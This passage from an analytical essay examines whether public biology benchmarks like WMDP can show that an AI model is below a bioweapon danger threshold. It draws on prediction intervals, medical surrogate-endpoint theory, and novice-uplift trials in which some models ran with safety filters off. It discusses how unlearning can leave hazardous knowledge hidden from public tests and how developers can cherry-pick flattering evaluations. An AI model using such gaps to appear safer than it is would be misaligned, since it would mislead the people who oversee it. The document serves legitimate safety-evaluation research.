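The leading models now score almost the same on WMDP. The three open models in the 2024 paper scored between 64% and 75% on its biology questions, but the four models in Meta's July 2026 results scored between 88.4% and 90.4%. Those four scores had a standard deviation of 0.85 points, about the same as the 0.87 points expected from the choice of 1,273 questions if the models were equally good. Some of the differences may be real, because all four models answered the same questions, but they are too small to be much use for prediction.

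Even a model that knows all the correct answers may score below 100%, because a few questions in any large set are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key.

Once a surrogate benchmark is saturated, its scores barely rise even if models keep improving on harder withheld items. Suppose, in the IRT formula from earlier, that an easy surrogate item has a difficulty of −2, a hard withheld item has a difficulty of 1.5, and both have a discrimination of 1. If a new model's ability rises from 1 to 2, its chance of success goes from 95% to 98% on the surrogate item and from 38% to 62% on the withheld item. An outsider would see only the three-point gain, which is well within the noise of most tests.

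Models have scored near the maximum on some public tests for years. In a small cybersecurity trial, *FUSE* tested three older models, including GPT-3.5, on 75 public questions, and none got more than one wrong. The same models' scores for resisting misuse in simulated attacks ranged from 31.6 to 61.2 out of 100.

Saturation is the easiest of these problems to detect because evaluators need only public scores. They can compare the spread of strong models' scores with the sampling error and count the questions that every strong model gets right. Dropping those questions helps only if enough hard questions with correct answer keys remain.

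### From multiple choice to practical tasks

Multiple-choice questions give clues that a practical task doesn't. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When they showed three language models only the answer options, all three picked the right answer on 405 of the 1,273 items (32%). Independent guessing would have produced about 20 such items. A model can therefore get a decent WMDP score by using these clues, and would do worse on a withheld test that asked for written answers.

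The test format can even change which safeguard appears to work better. O'Brien and colleagues removed guessable questions from their multiple-choice test. In a second test, they left the options out of the prompt and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. Models with circuit breaking scored lower on the multiple-choice test, while filtered models scored lower on the second test, where they did no better than chance. The strictly filtered model still scored 10 points above chance on multiple choice, which could reflect remaining knowledge or clues left in the test.

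Practical tasks often require many steps in a row, which magnifies small differences in reliability. If a task has ten steps and a model can't recover from a failed one, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the task 35% of the time, and one that succeeds 95% of the time completes it 60% of the time. The effect is usually weaker in practice because real agents can often correct their mistakes, but a saturated quiz could easily miss the difference between two such models.

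Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. According to Maier, Moonshot counted a hacking task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, scores of 90.5% and 81% would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 54% and 43%. A public test that allows one answer per question should not be expected to match a private test scored this way, even if both measure the same skill.

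Tools can make a surrogate understate a model's capability. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of threat-related papers, and their filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to use it. A filtered model could therefore do badly on a closed-book surrogate and well on a withheld task that lets it search for information.

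An evaluator can test for format effects by running the surrogate in several forms, for example with and without answer options, and with and without reference material. The reference material should be a fixed set of documents rather than the open internet, where the model could find the surrogate's answer key.

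## Can a public score show that a model is below a danger threshold?

A public score can show that a weak model is below the danger threshold if its predicted withheld score is far below it, but it can rarely show this for a strong model close to the threshold. A high correlation between public and withheld scores across a panel of models doesn't solve this, because the developer has to decide about one new model. That decision requires the model's likely withheld score and the chance of wrongly judging it to be below the threshold.

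### From a correlation to a margin of error

Suppose a developer has run a very large panel on both tests. Surrogate scores average 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points, withheld scores average 40% with a standard deviation of 12 points, and the two correlate at 0.95. The best straight-line prediction is

predicted withheld score = 40 + 0.76 × (surrogate score − 50)

where 0.76 is 0.95 × 12/15. The prediction errors have a standard deviation of

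12 × √(1 − 0.95²) = 3.7 points

About 95% of new models should score within 1.96 times this distance, or 7.3 points, of their predicted scores. This range, called a prediction interval, is wide for a correlation that seems almost perfect.

Suppose the danger threshold is 60% on the withheld test, and a new model scores just under 70% on the surrogate. Its predicted withheld score is 55%. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, there is still a 9% chance that its actual withheld score is above 60%.

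A small panel makes the interval wider, because the position and slope of the line are uncertain too. With n models, the interval extends either side of the prediction by

t × 3.7 × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

In the last term, the x in the numerator is the new model's surrogate score, and the sum is over the models in the panel. The term grows as that score gets further from the panel's average. The multiplier t replaces 1.96 and is larger for smaller panels (2.10 for 20 models and 2.45 for eight).

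| Models in the panel | 95% prediction interval for the new model | Chance that it is above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Very many | ±7.3 points | 9% |
| 20 | ±8.4 points | 11% |
| 8 | ±10.7 points | 15% |

Whether 9% is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so tests should mainly guard against overlooking one. To keep the chance of wrongly clearing a model at or below 5%, the developer in this example could clear only models predicted to score at least 6.2 points below the threshold. For a 1% limit, the margin would be 8.7 points.

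The developer could turn these margins into cut-offs on the public test. A surrogate score of 76% predicts a withheld score of 60%, but under the 5% rule the developer would clear only models that score below 68% on the surrogate. A model that scores 72% is probably below the danger threshold, but the developer would still have to run the withheld test. A model that scores 35% has a predicted withheld score more than 30 points below the threshold, so the margin hardly affects whether it is cleared.

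A correlation of 0.95 is also optimistic. WMDP's private biology set has 122 questions, and a mid-range score on a test of that size has a sampling error of more than 4 points, which is larger than the 3.7 points in the example. Even if the two tests otherwise agreed perfectly, the withheld test would need about 180 questions to reach 3.7 points. At a correlation of 0.80, the prediction interval would be ±14 points, and a model predicted to score 5 points below the threshold would have a 24% chance of being above it.

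### Checking predictions on models left out of the fit

These intervals assume that the new model resembles the panel. A developer can test the assumption by leaving some models out, fitting the line to the rest, and comparing the predicted scores with the real ones.

The easiest version leaves out one model at a time. With 20 models, the developer fits the line to 19, predicts the twentieth, and repeats this until each model has been left out once. The errors will usually look too small, because models closely related to the left-out one stay in the fit and pull the line towards it.

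Leaving out all of one developer's models removes this help. It shows how well the line would predict scores for a developer whose models have never taken the withheld test, which is often the case outsiders care about.

The hardest version leaves out every model released after a certain date. Later models tend to be stronger, so the line has to extend beyond the scores used to fit it. The formula above assumes that the relationship stays linear, so with 20 models it widens the interval only from ±8.1 points for an average model to ±9.4 points for one that scores 90% on the surrogate. If the surrogate is close to saturation, the real relationship bends upwards, and the line will consistently underestimate new models' scores on the private test. Developers may also have changed their training methods since the cut-off date, for example by filtering data, and the public questions have had longer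 to leak into training sets.

This version is the most relevant of the three checks because a developer would use the surrogate on its next model, which is always newer than those in the panel. However, it may leave only a few recent models to test.

In each version, the developer should report both the average error and its spread. An average error near zero means the line is neither too lenient nor too strict. The developer should also count how many left-out models fell outside their intervals, although a small panel gives only weak evidence of whether the intervals are reliable. If intervals labelled 95% contained only 85% of new models, a check on 20 models would still have at most one miss about 18% of the time.

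Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should rely on a harmless substitute for a dangerous task only if it predicts results on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25 in data not used for the fit. R² is the share of variation that a prediction explains. This might be a sensible first requirement, but an R² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.5. In the example, it would give a prediction interval of ±20 points, which is far too wide to show that a model is below the danger threshold.

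### The heart drugs that passed the surrogate test

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, usually because it is available sooner. Cancer trials, for example, often measure how long a tumour takes to grow instead of how long patients live.

The best-known failure is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable that drugs that suppress the extra beats would save lives. The CAST researchers gave such drugs to 2,309 patients. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and the researchers randomly assigned those patients to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already done well on the surrogate.

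The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) recorded 56 deaths among 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide (7.7%), and 22 among 725 on placebo (3.0%), over an average of ten months. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reported final totals of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The cause of the extra deaths was still unknown at that point.

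Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe three ways a surrogate can mislead, and each has a counterpart in AI testing. First, a surrogate may be associated with the outcome without causing it, as when general capability raises both a public and a withheld score. Second, it may reflect only one of a disease's several causal pathways, and a public test may similarly miss some routes to harm. Third, a treatment may have effects outside the disease process, and a developer's change to a model may likewise affect skills that the public test doesn't measure.

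### Prentice's criteria

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A test for any effect of the treatment on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the real outcome. Statisticians check this with four criteria:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the real outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the real outcome.
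4. Among patients with the same surrogate result, the real outcome does not depend on the treatment.

In CAST, the drugs suppressed the extra beats, but patients died more often. The drugs must therefore have affected survival in some way that the beats did not reflect, which violates the fourth criterion.

The following table shows how the terms carry over to AI models.

| Medicine | AI testing |
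|---|---|
| Patient | Model |
| Treatment | A change to a model, such as unlearning |
| Trial | One such change, tested on versions with and without it |
| Surrogate endpoint | Public surrogate score |
| Real outcome | Withheld score |

For unlearning, the fourth criterion requires an unlearned model and an ordinary model with the same public score to have the same withheld score. If the developer tuned the unlearning to lower the public score, the unlearned model will probably contain more hazardous knowledge than the ordinary one.

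Li and colleagues' test on Zephyr-7B can't settle this, because unlearning left both the public and private scores close to chance. The version they damaged with an older method, SSD, would be a better test because it still scored 50% on the public questions. If its private score were clearly higher than that of an ordinary model with a public score of 50%, the fourth criterion would fail.

The fourth criterion is also difficult to confirm, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. In 1992, Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains. This estimate isn't always a true proportion, because it can exceed 100%. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) reports an estimate of 134% for two large ovarian cancer trials,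 with an interval from 73% to 195%.

### Comparing patients and comparing trials

Buyse and Molenberghs replaced that proportion with two separate checks. The individual-level check is whether patients with better surrogate results also have better real outcomes, after adjusting for treatment. The trial-level check is whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the real outcome. Buyse and colleagues measure each relationship with an R² and require both values to be close to 1.

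Researchers compared the time until the disease progressed with the time until death in four ovarian cancer trials with 1,194 patients. R² was about 0.89 at the individual level and 0.94 at the trial level, and they accepted progression as a surrogate for survival. In a trial of a treatment for an eye disease, the surrogate was the change in patients' eyesight after six months, and the real outcome was the change on the same test after a year. R² was 0.48 at the individual level and 0.69 at the trial level, so they rejected the surrogate.

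For AI, individual-level agreement means that models with higher public scores also have higher withheld scores. Most of the correlations in earlier sections measure this across ordinary models. Trial-level agreement means that when an intervention lowers the public score by, say, 20 points, it lowers the withheld score by a predictable amount. A developer who has filtered a model's training data or made it unlearn virology needs trial-level evidence, which a correlation of 0.95 across ordinary models doesn't provide.

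Li and colleagues' experiment on Zephyr-7B counts as a single trial in this sense. Buyse and colleagues explain that one trial is enough to calculate the ratio between the two effects, but not a prediction interval for the next treatment. In the Zephyr-7B experiment, the private score fell about as much as the public one, so the ratio was close to 1. Nobody can tell from this one experiment how much the ratio would vary with another model or unlearning method.

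With several such experiments, researchers could run the kind of check that Buyse and colleagues ran on their cancer data. They used the two larger trials to predict the treatment's effect on survival in the two smaller ones. On a logarithmic scale, the predicted effects were 0.17 and 0.10, and the observed effects were 0.14 and 0.03. The predictions were fairly close, but their standard errors were 0.13 and 0.20, so neither prediction could show whether the treatment worked in that trial. A surrogate that passes validation can therefore still be too imprecise for an individual decision.

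Evidence that supports a surrogate for one type of treatment may not apply to another. Weir and Taylor describe a framework in which the highest grade of evidence requires randomised trials in the same disease and with the same class of treatment. By that standard, experiments on unlearning would not validate a surrogate for models with filtered training data.

Germany's health technology institute considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the correlation is at least 0.85. A benchmark with an observed correlation of 0.95 would need about 15 models to pass. Passing doesn't guarantee a precise prediction, because a true correlation of 0.85 would give a prediction interval of ±12 points in the example above. A danger threshold is closer to what Weir and Taylor call the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which one can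 conclude that a real benefit exists. The 68% cut-off in the example works similarly.

People also skip this step in medicine. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 US cancer drug authorisations that relied on surrogate endpoints. For 61% of them, the reviewers found no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

In some ways, AI developers have an easier task than doctors. They can test the same model with and without a change, which is impossible with a patient and a drug at the same time. Repeating the experiment on another model may take days, whereas a drug trial can take years.

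Other differences from drug trials make the problem harder. A trial can enrol thousands of largely unrelated patients, while a model panel might have 20 models, many of them related. Unlike a patient taking a blood test, a model can also be tuned by its developer until its surrogate score looks right.

The most serious difference is that the CAST researchers could count deaths. Nobody can run a trial in which people try to build real weapons, so the withheld score, which is only another test result, stands in for the real outcome.

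### Choosing flattering questions and models

Only the holder of a withheld test can compare it with a surrogate, and the holder may want the comparison to look good. Suppose a developer has withheld scores for ten models and compares them with 20 public benchmarks, each of which has a true correlation of 0.73 with the withheld test. (Epoch AI found this to be the median correlation between public benchmarks.) If the chance errors were independent, the highest of the 20 measured correlations would be about 0.93. The developer could truthfully report that correlation without mentioning the other 19.

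A developer could use the same trick with individual questions, keeping the public ones that best track the withheld scores of the models already tested. The resulting surrogate would look excellent on those models and do worse on new ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw a similar drop with HarmBench, where the items they picked using half of their models discriminated much less well in the other half.

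Leaving out models that don't fit the trend can also raise the correlation. In Meta's June 2026 results, molecular biology and pathogen scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 across six models. Meta published all six, but without Muse Spark and Gemini 3.1 Pro the correlation would have been 0.80. A developer could easily justify excluding a model, for example by citing its refusal rate or saying that the version is outdated.

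A developer can rule out many forms of selective reporting by publishing a plan before anyone sees the results. The plan should name the surrogate questions, the models, the scoring rule, the treatment of refusals, the danger threshold and the largest acceptable chance of wrongly clearing a model. Readers could then check whether the published comparison followed the plan. A plan doesn't help if the developer has already tried 20 surrogates in private, or if it never publishes a disappointing result.

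An independent assessor could prevent both by choosing the models, running the two tests and publishing the results whatever they are. The details of a withheld test may be too sensitive for a public plan, so Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that national AI safety institutes keep access-controlled registries and review the methods before data collection begins. But an assessor couldn't stop a developer from training its next model on the public questions.

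The heart drugs may be a warning here too. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts the philosopher Holman's argument that they were a case of massive sponsorship bias, in which the drug industry's financial interests shaped the evidence.

### How much do high-scoring models help people?

The danger from a model depends on what a person can do with its help, which a withheld test of the model's own answers does not measure. Two studies published in 2026 measured how much models helped novices, one on computer-based tasks and one in a laboratory, with very different results.

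The computer-based study, by Zhang and colleagues, also supplied the expert scores for SecureBio's tests. Its 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks, for up to 13 hours on the longest, either with several AI models or with only the internet. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to 17% and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it on the virology test, and 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it on the pathogen test.

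The one exception was a long virology task, on which the group without AI scored 58% and the group with AI scored 53%. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, so there was less for the models to add. Zhang and colleagues also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the result is less reliable than the others.

A model's own score poorly predicted what novices achieved with it. On molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the best model alone scored 21%, while novices with AI scored 28%.

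The laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial with 153 novices. The novices had eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of producing a virus, using a harmless stand-in. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The researchers chose these models for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the virology test.

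In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, and the difference was not significant (P = 0.759). The largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

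The trial by Hong and colleagues is a good example of fixing choices in advance. They registered the main outcome before participants started, and the statistical plan before they knew who had used AI. Staff mixed the samples from the two groups so that the assessors couldn't tell which group a sample came from.

However, so few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. Finding no significant difference therefore doesn't mean that AI made no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend asking instead whether the whole interval is below the level of concern. If that level is a fivefold improvement, as in Anthropic's trial of planning a bioweapon acquisition, the laboratory result meets this test because its interval ends at 2.62. The result on computer-based tasks does not, because its interval for the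 odds extends to 6.87.

Passing would show only that those models are below the threshold when novices use them on simplified tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because models and people's skill in using them keep improving. Experts might also benefit more, because novices often can't recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. The models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences in one task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

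The two studies differ in their participants, tasks and measures, so the gap between them doesn't show exactly how much a written test overstates practical help. Surrogate endpoints in medical trials also tend to overstate effects. Weir and Taylor cite a comparison in which trials with surrogate endpoints reported treatment effects 28% to 48% larger on average than trials measuring outcomes that matter to patients.

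Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's effect on people directly from its public benchmark scores, and running human trials only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. This approach would not need the withheld test, but fitting the prediction formula requires measured effects for many models. Participants in both 2026 studies could switch between several models, so neither study gives a separate result for each model.
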